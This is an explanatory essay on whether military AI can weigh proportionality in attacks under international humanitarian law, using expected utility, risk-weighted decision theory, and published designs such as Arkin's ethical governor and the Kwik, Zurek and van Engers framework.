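# Can military AI weigh moral trade-offs? Expected utility, risk and human judgement in decisions to use force

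## What a commander weighs before an attack

Military artificial intelligence is software that finds targets, predicts what a weapon will do, recommends attacks or, in some weapons, carries them out. Many of these tasks contribute to decisions that are partly moral. An attack on a military target may kill civilians nearby, and sparing them may mean that the attacker loses soldiers or leaves the target standing. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, permits some of these deaths but requires whoever orders the attack to weigh them against what the attack will gain. Lawyers, philosophers and officers disagree about whether a machine could do that weighing and whether it should.

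The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) retells a case from a textbook by the military lawyer Gary Solis. An American captain was under fire and had to get two wounded men to safety. He knew that a mother and a child were in a building in front of him. He tried other ways of driving the occupants out, then fired missiles at the building. The missiles killed the mother and child, and probably some Taliban fighters.

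To make the problem harder, Zając supposes that the wounded men would have died without evacuation. The captain then had to weigh the military advantage of killing the fighters and the danger to his own men against the harm to two civilians.

### The rule of proportionality

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rule of proportionality that governs the commander's choice. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits any attack "which may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", civilian injuries or damage to civilian property, alone or together, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires the people who plan and launch attacks to refrain from any attack that would break this rule, and to cancel or suspend one already under way if it turns out to break it. The United States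 has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts proportionality as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

In June 2016 the ICRC and Université Laval brought about twenty military and legal experts to Quebec to discuss how commanders apply the proportionality rule. Laurent Gisel recorded their debates in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*. To apply the rule, someone must estimate the harm, assess the advantage and judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to it. Zając argues that different people can carry out these steps.

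Collateral damage estimation means predicting how much civilian harm a given weapon will cause at a given place and time. For example, an estimate might cover whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge would also bring down the apartment block beside it. Zając calls this physics rather than ethics, and armed forces already use software for it. But somebody still has to decide which harms to count. If the bomb also damages a power station, some people may die days later because their phones are dead and they cannot call an ambulance. Zając insists that these deaths belong in the estimate, but concedes that some lawyers read the law more narrowly.

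Assessing military advantage depends less on physics. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits that advantage to taking ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces, but the same target's value can vary widely. In Zając's example, a lone tank matters far more if it blocks the road that an offensive will use. According to Gisel, the Quebec experts likewise said that a tank about to fire on one's own soldiers can justify more civilian harm than the same tank standing idle. A platoon leader seldom knows how one tank affects the campaign and acts for simpler reasons, such as the fear that it will kill him. Scholars have studied military advantage less thoroughly than civilian harm, according to *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point.

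The commander must still judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to that advantage, and the rule gives no formula for doing so. Military manuals mostly offer easy cases. Among those that Gisel collects, bombarding a village because of a single sniper is disproportionate, but striking an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the field beside it is not. Many cases fall between these extremes. One expert in Quebec imagined such a case and saw no straight answer to it. The strike would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and would damage a nearby school.

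### The reasonable military commander

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the law assesses the captain's decision on the information reasonably available to him when he fired. His attack would not become unlawful merely because the building turned out to hold no fighters. If he had good reason to expect an attack to kill a dozen people for no military advantage, a miss would not excuse it.

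The standard is what a reasonable military commander, competent and acting in good faith, would have decided with the information available. An international tribunal used a similar test in 2003, at the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges thought that shelling off-duty soldiers in a crowd of 200 civilians would clearly fail the test.

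Some of the experts in Gisel's account worried that reasonableness alone is hardly a standard. Others replied that officers who train on the same scenarios learn roughly the same outer limits and still use their own judgement within them. On that view, two reasonable commanders can make opposite decisions about the same building and both stay within the law. So except in extreme cases, there is no agreed correct answer against which to judge a commander's decision, or a machine's. Experiments are needed to find out how widely experts really differ.

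Lawyers also dispute whether the captain may count his own men's lives as part of the military advantage. Most of the Quebec experts would let him, because he was defending troops under fire. Many of them would not allow it for an attack planned in advance. The soldiers would be safest if the operation never took place, so their safety cannot be a gain from it. If it counted, a commander could justify more civilian deaths by sending more soldiers into danger. One expert would leave soldiers' lives out altogether, since the risk comes with their work and the state may not shift it onto civilians.

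Gisel reports that experts disagreed more sharply about whether a soldier may make a disproportionate attack if it is his only way to survive. Some thought the law forbids it. Others found this unrealistic and said that soldiers must take risks, but that no law can require them to accept death without defending themselves.

### A price on someone's life

The same trade-off arises outside firefights. *Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (2012) poses a choice between an air strike that would kill more enemy civilians and a ground assault that would kill more of the attacker's own soldiers. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), by the US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung, describes a pilot hunting an anti-aircraft missile system. She can attack from long range, which is safer for her, or from close in, where she is more likely to destroy it. Either way,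 she accepts some risk to herself and to bystanders in return for some chance of success. The officers write that such a trade-off "puts a price on life". It also assigns a value to the military objective.

Choosing between targets works the same way. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual denied that customary law contains this duty, according to an analysis on the legal website Just Security. An officer who relies on the manual and picks a target that puts civilians in more danger has still decided that something was worth the extra danger.

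This is why many people hold that every part of a decision to attack involves moral judgement. Every option does some harm, including doing nothing. If the captain had held his fire, his two wounded men would have suffered for it. The experts in Quebec likewise observed that commanders take "strong ethical positions" when they assign values to civilian harm.

I would be easy to read too much into such prices, however.

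A single choice puts a limit on how a commander weighs civilian lives against military gain, but it does not show the exact trade-off he would accept. The captain's decision to fire implies that he thought the gain was worth two civilian lives. We cannot tell from it whether he would have fired if he had expected three deaths, or whether he would have stood by that judgement on a calmer day.

Part of the decision is also factual. DeWees and colleagues would have machines list the options, describe the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each one is. Commanders would decide how much of one good is worth giving up for another. This division is based on expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. But fact and value don't separate as cleanly as the division suggests, because somebody must decide whether deaths from a power cut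 count before a machine can usefully predict how many there will be.

### Two lives for two

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Hurka considers how a country should weigh the lives on each side. He argues that once a war has begun, a country may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own, and may favour its own civilians somewhat over the enemy's. Weighing its soldiers against enemy civilians is harder. A responsible commander sees the country's soldiers as something like family. But they are also soldiers, and those who volunteered accepted a risk of death that the civilians never did. Hurka finds no deeper value that would settle the matter. He judges by intuition that the two considerations are about equal, and concludes that a country should give the life of one of its soldiers roughly the same weight as the life of one enemy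 civilian.

Because Hurka says "roughly", an act that saves 100 soldiers and kills 101 civilians is not necessarily wrong for him, but one that kills significantly more civilians than it saves soldiers is. By this measure, it was acceptable for the captain to kill two civilians to save two soldiers. Zając infers that if the captain had seen two mothers in the house with two children each, he could not justifiably have fired, and would have had to let his men die or attempt something more heroic.

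Hurka also applies the ratio to whole campaigns. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of anti-aircraft fire, and bombed less accurately as a result. He finds it hard to believe that occasionally flying lower would have caused more NATO deaths than it prevented among Yugoslav civilians.

The ratio is only as reliable as the intuition behind it, and other people's intuitions differ. The philosopher Jeff McMahan uses "priority of combatants" for the view that soldiers may, to some degree, put their own lives ahead of enemy civilians'. Paul Christopher, whom Hurka discusses, holds instead that soldiers' lives weigh less.

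In *A Theory of Jus in Bello Proportionality*, the legal philosopher Adil Haque (2015) sets a stricter test, under which an attack is proportionate only if it prevents substantially greater harm than it inflicts on civilians. An attack that saved two lives but killed two civilians would fail, unless killing the fighters also protected other people. In a later book, which Zając quotes, Haque adds a presumption that harming civilians is wrong unless the attackers have decisive reason to believe it justified. Combatants should therefore "refrain from attacks that are not clearly proportionate".

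The presumption matters most when the facts are uncertain, as they usually are. The captain could hardly have been certain that his missiles would kill the fighters, or that his men would die without help. Haque treats such doubts as reasons to hold fire. Zając, by contrast, reads the law as banning only excessive harm, so an attack in the grey area may go ahead. The ICRC's commentary says that civilians' interests should prevail where there is reason for hesitation, but Zając thinks this passage still allows some disproportion. Anyone who programs a machine to apply the rule has to pick one of these defaults, because the software must do something when the balance is unclear.

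### Machines that advise and machines that attack

A decision-support system gives a commander information, predictions or recommendations but does not attack. It might have given the captain estimates of how many people were in the building, how likely a missile was to kill them and how long his wounded could wait, but he would still have decided whether to fire.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so people make their judgement earlier, when they decide where to send it and what limits to give it. Zając suggests that an officer could fix in advance how much civilian harm a particular target would justify, and leave the weapon to estimate the harm and compare it with that limit. A sudden firefight like the captain's leaves little chance to set a limit in advance.

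Arguments about both kinds of machine tend to confuse three questions: whether a machine can produce answers that a reasonable commander could have given, whether producing them amounts to moral judgement or only a good imitation of it, and whether anyone should allow a machine to decide. Software might match experienced officers in case after case without understanding why a child's death matters. Even if a machine did understand this, it might still be wrong to put it in charge if nobody then had to answer for the deaths.

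In 2023, Zając denied that software without human-level intelligence could judge what is excessive. He still argued for letting autonomous weapons fight where there are no civilians to harm, which covers most naval and almost all aerial combat, and where commanders have made that judgement beforehand.

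## The decision written as expected utility, and where risk enters

A commander who judges beforehand how much civilian harm a target would justify has to express that judgement in a form software can use. DeWees and colleagues take such a form from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. They divide a decision into four steps, which they think are the same for a pilot in the air and a general in a distant headquarters.

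### The four steps

The pilot hunting the missile system first lists her alternatives, the long-range attack and the close one. She then defines four possible outcomes for each, since she may or may not destroy the system and may or may not survive. Next she estimates how likely each outcome is under each attack. Finally, she sets the value trade-offs by putting the target, her own life and the lives of bystanders and enemy fighters on a single scale.

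The rest is arithmetic. The expected utility of an option is

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each u is the value of an outcome and each p is the probability of that outcome if she takes the option. The theory recommends the option with the highest total.

DeWees and colleagues illustrate the last step with a commander who gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two carriers at the loss of two fighters, because both total 1,000 points. If she strongly prefers one of these results, she should correct her points, or software that uses them will make choices she does not want. The example assumes that the second carrier is worth as much as the first, but sinking an enemy's last carrier might matter much more.

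The officers warn that "rational" in this sense does not mean ethical. The procedure serves whatever values the commander puts in.

They also admit that pilots do not work through such sums in the cockpit, and they do not think pilots should. People have long disagreed about whether soldiers can use the method at all. In an appendix to the National Research Council's *Improving the Decision Making Abilities of Small Unit Leaders* (2012), dissenters objected that a chapter of the report portrayed utility-based analysis as a technique that had failed repeatedly and been replaced by newer ones. They thought the US Marines should use it more. A computer can easily do the sums, but somebody still has to supply the values.

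### An attack with the numbers filled in

In an invented version of the pilot's choice, destroying the missile system adds 100 points, losing the pilot subtracts 400, and each expected civilian death subtracts w, a number nobody has chosen yet. Enemy crew deaths and staying at home both score zero.

| | Close attack | Distant attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the target | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of losing the pilot | 0.12 | 0.02 |
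| Expected civilian deaths | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Expected utility | 42 − 0.2w | 52 − w |

The close attack gets 90 points for its chance of success, loses 48 for the danger to the pilot and loses 0.2w for the danger to the civilians. The distant attack gets 60, loses 8 for the pilot and loses w for the civilians. Because the values are added, it makes no difference whether the pilot is more likely to die when the attack fails. If her death in a failed attack were worse than the two losses added together, the calculation would need a separate probability for each of the four outcomes.

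The two attacks score the same when w is 12.5. The distant attack is better below that value, and the close attack is better above it. The close attack's score falls to zero at 210, and beyond that neither attack is worth making. More data about missiles, or about who lives near the target, would not show what w should be, but it could change the value at which the two attacks score the same. If better intelligence halved the civilian deaths expected from the distant attack, that value would rise to about 33.

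When w is 12.5, the pilot's life counts for as much as the lives of 32 civilians, so anyone who prefers the distant attack here must value her life at least that highly. Hurka's rough equality between one's own soldiers and enemy civilians would put w at about 400, and then the pilot should not fly the mission. She should go only if the target is worth more than about 142 points, or a little over a third of a life. A missile system that would probably kill somebody if left alone would be worth more than that.

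The dispute about whether to count soldiers' lives also matters here, because the pilot's safety is the only reason to attack from long range. Without the pilot's life, the scores become 90 − 0.2w and 60 − w, and the close attack scores higher however much weight a civilian death carries.

The score alone also can't determine whether an attack is legal. An attack that scores slightly below zero is expected to do a little more harm than good by the commander's own values, but the rule of proportionality forbids only excessive harm. Someone would still have to decide how low the score must be before the harm is excessive.

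The probabilities are also less certain than they look in the table. An estimate of 0.2 civilian deaths depends on which past strikes the analyst compares with this one: all strikes with the same missile, strikes in towns, or strikes on similar streets at night. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* (Burri, 2022) challenges moral theories that make an act's permissibility depend on the size of the risk one person imposes. If that risk has no single correct figure, the third step also involves a choice.

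### What expected utility assumes

DeWees and colleagues justify combining values and probabilities in this way by saying that it gives the best results in the long run. Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, thinks this justification is useless to people who believe in moral duties, himself included, because good results over many decisions do not excuse wronging somebody in one of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out a more technical answer from decision theorists. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Anyone who chooses this way also meets all four conditions, so a person who rejects one of them has a reason to reject the formula.

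Completeness requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. This fails if some values have no common scale, as may be true of military advantage and civilian lives.

Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence is that people with circular preferences will pay to swap one option for the next until they are back where they started, with less money. Lazar thinks moral permissions may still violate transitivity, and borrows a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You may go golfing rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment, but you may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment.

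Continuity requires that if A is the worst of three outcomes, C the best and B in between, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So however terrible an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking for a modest gain. According to the encyclopedia, many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Someone who refuses to accept even the smallest chance of killing a civilian, whatever the military advantage, rejects continuity.

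Independence requires the person to ignore whatever two options have in common. If fog would force a squadron to cancel either of two attack plans, the chance of fog should make no difference to which plan is better.

If all four conditions hold, gambles can measure values. If an officer would accept up to a 25 percent risk of killing one civilian to be sure of destroying the target worth 100 points, then for that officer a quarter of w equals 100, so w is 400. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number would leave every choice unchanged. DeWees and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which developers put realistic hypothetical choices to commanders and work out their values from the answers.

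### Two deaths for certain, or a small chance of 150

Suppose a commander has two ways to destroy a target. Option A will certainly kill two civilians. Option B has a 99 percent chance of killing nobody and a 1 percent chance of killing 150, because there may be a shelter under the building. If each death counts as −1, A scores −2 and B scores −1.5, so B has the higher expected utility.

A commander might still choose A to rule out a massacre. Expected utility theory can allow for this, but only by changing the values. The commander would have to hold that 150 deaths at once are worse than 200 separate deaths.

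Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational decision depends on values, probabilities and a risk attitude, which is how much extra weight the decision-maker gives to bad but unlikely outcomes. Two people with different risk attitudes could therefore agree on how bad and how likely each outcome is and still reasonably choose differently.

Her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. Expected utility would weight an improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak first puts the probability through a function r, which stands for the person's risk attitude:

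REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The outcomes run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and each P is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. The function r gives 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it never decreases as the probability rises. If r(p) is p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) is p squared, an improvement with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.64, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.09, so the person gives bad outcomes more weight than they would under expected utility.

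Buchak gives the example of a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a start-up that could be worth anywhere from 1 to 7. The start-up has a slightly higher expected utility, at 4.01. It scores only 3.10 for someone who avoids risk and uses p squared, and 4.88 for someone who likes risk and uses the square root of p.

With p squared, option A still scores −2, because its result is certain. Option B starts at −150 and gains 0.99² × 150, or about 147.01, for a total of about −2.99. The cautious commander therefore chooses A. Squaring nearly doubles the weight of the 1 percent chance. Expected utility would favour B until the number of people at risk reached 200, but this commander switches to A at just over 100.

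*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the rule so that the worst outcome can have infinite weight. A commander who weighted outcomes this way would kill 149 people for certain rather than accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing 150. Some caution looks reasonable, but this seems excessive.

Risk attitude also makes values harder to measure. The officer who would accept at most a 25 percent risk of killing a civilian seemed to have set w at 400. If that officer follows Buchak's rule with p squared, the same answer puts w at about 229. We cannot tell from one answer how much of the officer's reluctance comes from the value of the life and how much from dislike of risk. Software that inferred w from such answers could therefore put it at 400 when the officer's value is about 229.

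### Plans that come apart

The main objection to Buchak's rule is that people who follow it may act against their own interests when they make several decisions in a row. This could happen because her theory replaces the independence axiom with a weaker condition.

Suppose the commander has to plan the evening before, when there is only a 10 percent chance that the mission will go ahead. If it does not, nobody dies. With p squared, A now scores −0.38 and B about −0.30, so the commander plans to use B. When the order comes through in the morning, the scores return to −2 for A and −2.99 for B, and the commander switches to A, although neither option has changed.

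A commander who foresaw this would accept a small certain loss to prevent it. Committing to B that evening, at a loss equivalent to 0.05 of a death, would score about −0.35, which is still better than −0.38. But anyone who could stick to B could have it without that loss. The commander has accepted the loss in order to decide before useful, free information arrives. Someone who maximised expected utility would favour B both times and have no reason to do this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a person always seeks free evidence that may bear on the decision.

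Buchak maintains that none of these arguments shows that her rule is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defends paying to avoid evidence by distinguishing what it is rational to believe from what it is rational to do. Other opponents of expected utility say that a person should choose the best plan at the start and keep to it. Their critics ask how someone who now prefers A could rationally choose B because the plan requires it. A weapon that nobody could reprogram would avoid this difficulty, but only because its officers had made the choice the evening before. The objection is serious for a system that constantly receives new reports and revises its recommendations.

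None of this settles how cautious a commander should be with other people's lives. Lazar imagines a villain who forces you to flip a coin or roll a die. If the coin lands heads, he kills Alf and Betty, and if it lands tails, he kills neither. If you roll the die, he kills exactly one of them. If you refuse, he kills all three of you. The expected number of deaths is one whether you flip or roll, but a cautious person would roll the die and a bold one would flip the coin.

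It seems natural to let people be as bold as they like, within reason, when they risk only their own lives. Lazar reports that Buchak would have people who risk others' lives adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that any of those affected could reasonably hold. Lazar is not sure about this, and thinks the right degree of caution also depends on how bad the worst case is. A civilian near the target has usually had no say in which attitude the commander should take.

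In the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that people are often cautious about small gambles in a way that does not fit how they treat large ones. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but does not specify which attitude should change. A designer who wants a machine to be consistent therefore still has to decide how cautious to make it.

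The answer may also depend on whether one considers a single decision or many together, as Thoma argues in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021). Her example is self-driving cars, but the point applies to options A and B. One commander who picks B takes a 1 percent chance of a massacre. If the same software made 10,000 unrelated choices of this kind, always picking A would kill 20,000 people. Always picking B would kill about 15,000 on average, and almost certainly fewer than 20,000. The designer therefore has a much stronger reason to favour B than the commander does, even if they are equally cautious. But always picking B would also produce around a hundred massacres, so some people will think the total is the wrong measure.

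### Rights, intentions and doubtful targets

The calculation so far gives every civilian death the same weight. An attack that kills two bystanders would score the same as one that deliberately kills two civilians to frighten the rest, if the military gain were equal. Most people think the deliberate killing is much worse, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks aimed at civilians however great the gain. The calculation also contains nothing like a right, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the two deaths.

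Some of this can go into the values. The encyclopedia notes that the description of an outcome may include how it came about, so "a civilian killed on purpose" can count as worse than "a civilian killed as a side effect". It may also include who did the killing. Lazar uses this to explain why someone may not kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing two. On this account, each of us has a special reason not to be the killer.

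Absolute prohibitions are much harder to fit into expected utility. A ban on killing civilians would keep every pilot on the ground if it covered any act that might kill one, and would almost never apply if it covered only acts certain to do so. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* considers both versions and then the common-sense compromise of forbidding any act whose risk exceeds some threshold. Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls this compromise arbitrary because nothing seems to explain why the threshold should be one figure rather than another.

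Whether a risk falls below a threshold can also depend on how risks are combined or divided. If the limit is 10 percent, two strikes that each have a 6 percent chance of killing a civilian are permissible separately, but together their risk is almost 12 percent. Lazar raises a related problem with ignoring very unlikely possibilities. An analyst could split "there are civilians in the building" into "civilians on the first floor", "civilians on the second floor" and so on, until each possibility was unlikely enough to ignore.

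Lazar (2017), in *In dubious battle*, finds insurmountable problems with a threshold modelled on the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. He would rather adapt decision theory to an ethics of duties and rights, partly because engineers already build machines on probability and decision theory. Unless philosophers develop an alternative, he argues, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists", judging acts only by how good the outcomes are.

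Lazar agrees with the standard theory that we can compare the strength of our reasons, at least roughly, and that a reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies. But he rejects its requirement that we always choose the option with the highest total, because of cases like these. You may divert a runaway trolley away from ten people, although it will then kill two others. If you can stop only one of two trolleys, you may save your son rather than ten strangers. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people. These judgements are inconsistent on a single scale, because if your son outweighs the ten and the ten outweigh the two, your son should outweigh the two.

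His solution is to distinguish reasons that permit an act from reasons that require it. On one version of his rule, you may always choose the best option, and you may choose a worse one if every better option would mean an unreasonable sacrifice for you or would be better only for you. Unlike standard expected utility, this rule might leave a pilot free to turn down a very dangerous attack even though the attack would do the most good overall.

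Lazar also disagrees with Buchak about where caution belongs. He would put it into the values rather than add a general risk function, because the moral importance of a risk depends on what kind of risk it is. His main example is the killing of innocent people, which he thinks is worse the more likely it was when the killer acted.

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, defends this view with the example of Allie, a demolition worker who blows up a building and kills Bruce, trapped inside. In one version, she had checked the building and thought there was a 1 percent chance that somebody was there. In the other, she had heard a voice that might have come from a television, and put the chance at 80 percent. Most philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second version, or that she acted wrongly given what she believed. Lazar goes further and holds that the killing itself is a more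 serious wrong in the second version.

Part of his argument is a calculation like the pilot's. If Allie goes ahead at an 80 percent risk of killing Bruce, she treats not killing an innocent person as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At a 1 percent risk, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. Taking the higher risk therefore shows greater disrespect for Bruce. Her willingness to act at such odds also leaves him less secure, because his survival depends more on luck.

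If Lazar is right, a fixed w is a mistake. An 80 percent chance of killing one innocent person and eighty separate 1 percent chances both amount to 0.8 expected deaths, so they count equally under a fixed w. On his view the single large risk is worse, so w has to rise with the probability of causing a death.

The same reasoning applies when Allie is unsure who the target is. In another version, a sniper is shooting into a crowd and Allie sees a man on a building with what looks like a rifle. The man is actually Bruce, holding a camera with a long lens. If she has checked through a telescope and is 99 percent sure he is the sniper, killing him wrongs him less than if she can barely see him and is only 20 percent sure. For this kind of doubt, Lazar thinks the wrong grows faster and faster as the probability of innocence rises.

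In *Sparing Civilians*, Lazar argues that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers partly because a civilian is more likely to be innocent. Benbaji (2017), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, replies that this argument protects civilians less robustly than Lazar promises. A protection that depends on probable innocence weakens as soon as an intelligence report casts suspicion on a particular civilian, even if the report is false.

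## Programs designed to apply the proportionality rule

Expected utility theory does not specify the hardest quantities: the value of a civilian life, the value of the target and the point at which harm becomes excessive. Developers of software that applies the proportionality rule must set these values or let someone else set them. Researchers have published several designs since 2007, and in all of them people supply the values, although at different times and in different forms.

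### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, finished a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the project's two aims. The first was to develop an artificial "conscience" that would keep an armed robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement, the orders governing when it may use force. Arkin hoped that such robots might behave more humanely than soldiers do under extreme stress. The second was to find out what people thought of autonomous robots that kill. In the project's survey, 56 percent of respondents rejected the killing of people by autonomous robots, and 66 percent wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers.

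The robot's ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast, deals with proportionality. It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and can pass, alter or block any attack the software proposes.

The governor receives the proposed attack, a description of the target from the robot's sensors, a measure of how certain the identification is, and a list of constraints. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in permanent memory, while constraints from the rules of engagement change with the mission. Each constraint is a statement in formal logic. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

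The program then works in a fixed order. It holds fire if the identification is less certain than a threshold set before the mission. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies. It also blocks the attack unless an order requires it, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, so the robot never fires merely because the law permits it.

If the attack is still possible, the governor looks for the least destructive way to carry it out. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position that would work. It discards positions that break a prohibition, such as any that would damage a hospital. For each of the others it estimates what the designers call "carnage", a total that covers damaged buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest total and checks the expected harm against a table:

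| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (low) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (high) | High |

If the harm is above the limit, the program switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack.

The program takes the necessity of a target as an input rather than working it out. The designers filled in the table with values that they described as purely hypothetical. The table does not specify how many deaths count as low or medium. It also has no category above high, so it forbids nothing for a target at level 5. The legal rule contains no such exemption for important targets. Zając objects that grids like this one only move the vagueness, because officers will argue about the names of the categories instead of the word "excessive".

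Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone searching for enemy forces. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its control software ordered an attack. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked it. In another test, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The target had a necessity of 2, which allows low collateral damage. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would leave both buildings undamaged but might kill anyone in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

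The drone also carried smaller missiles. In the invented weapons data, a missile endangered civilians within 20 feet and had a 20 percent chance of destroying a small convoy. The bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and had a 90 percent chance. Under the published procedure, the program would never have evaluated the missiles, because it stops at the first weapon that meets the limit. It finds the least harmful way to use that weapon, even though another weapon might do less harm. At a necessity of 1, the program would have rejected the bomb and moved on to the missiles.

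The design also assumes that the robot can reliably tell fighters from civilians. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) quotes Arkin describing his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

### The legal tests as formulas

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers use a ratio where Arkin used a table. They presented their framework in 2022 at COINE, a workshop on software agents. They built it around the targeting cycle, the routine NATO commanders follow for an attack. The commander reviews the goals of the operation, examines possible targets, compares weapons, assigns one, carries out the attack and assesses the results. Legal tests apply at particular points in this cycle, and the framework has a separate module for each test.

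The software would take in the commander's goals and intelligence about the battlefield. It would use the intelligence to list possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and timing, and to predict the possible results of each attack and their probabilities. People would score a sample of results by hand for military advantage and civilian harm, and a machine-learning model would learn to score new results in the same way. The software would then weight the scores by the probabilities, as in expected utility, to calculate an expected military advantage, MA, and an expected incidental harm, IH, for each attack.

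An attack passes the proportionality test if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. Kwik and colleagues give p no value.

Two other tests compare attacks. If two targets offer about the same advantage, the software must choose the one with less civilian harm. Among all the attacks, it must also choose the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Other modules remove attacks that break a treaty or fall short of the commander's goals, and the software ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

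Suppose one attack has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1, and another has an advantage of 50 and a harm of 6. Their ratios of harm to advantage are 0.1 and 0.12, so both are proportionate if p is 0.2. If p is 0.11, only the first is.

The lowest-ratio test can rule out too much. If the commander's goals require an advantage of at least 40, the smaller attack falls short and the larger one fails the lowest-ratio test, so neither is allowed, even with p at 0.2. Yet Kwik and colleagues explain that the law lets a commander reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage, so their formula is stricter than the rule it represents. A programmer who noticed the problem could fix it by applying the commander's goals first.

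The legal tests in the framework are explicit rules, so an investigator could check afterwards why an attack passed. The learned scores may be much harder to explain. Kwik and colleagues accept this because the law does not set rigid standards for how commanders assess advantage and harm either. But an investigator can question a commander, and might learn from the software only that one score was small enough relative to another, not why it gave either score.

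In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) present a fuller version of the design. A commander could use all of it or only part, for instance to let a drone choose the least harmful approach to a target the commander had already approved. They think the main difficulty is scoring the results, and that balancing the scores is comparatively easy. All commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, and a simple formula can capture that. It is less clear whether destroying a museum with all its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside.

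Zurek and colleagues also suggest that the software could ignore extremely unlikely outcomes if it ran too slowly. Option B in the earlier example had a 1 percent chance of killing 150 people in a shelter and otherwise killed nobody, so with a cut-off of 2 percent, the software would score it as harmless.

### Winter's utilitarian calculus

The people who score results for such a system would still need a way to compare a destroyed tank with a dead civilian. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), the legal scholar Elliot Winter proposed one based on utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges acts by how much happiness and suffering they cause. He argues that proportionality is already a utilitarian principle, because it also weighs good results against bad ones. Programmers could therefore start from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century calculus.

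Bentham's method adds up the pleasures and pains that an act would cause to everyone it affects. It measures each by its intensity, duration, likelihood and nearness in time, among other things. Winter would replace pleasure with military gain, and pain with harm. To measure both in the same unit, he follows a suggestion by Michael Newton and Larry May, who wrote a book on proportionality, and counts gain as lives saved and injuries prevented. If an artillery piece would otherwise kill six people, destroying it counts as a gain of six lives.

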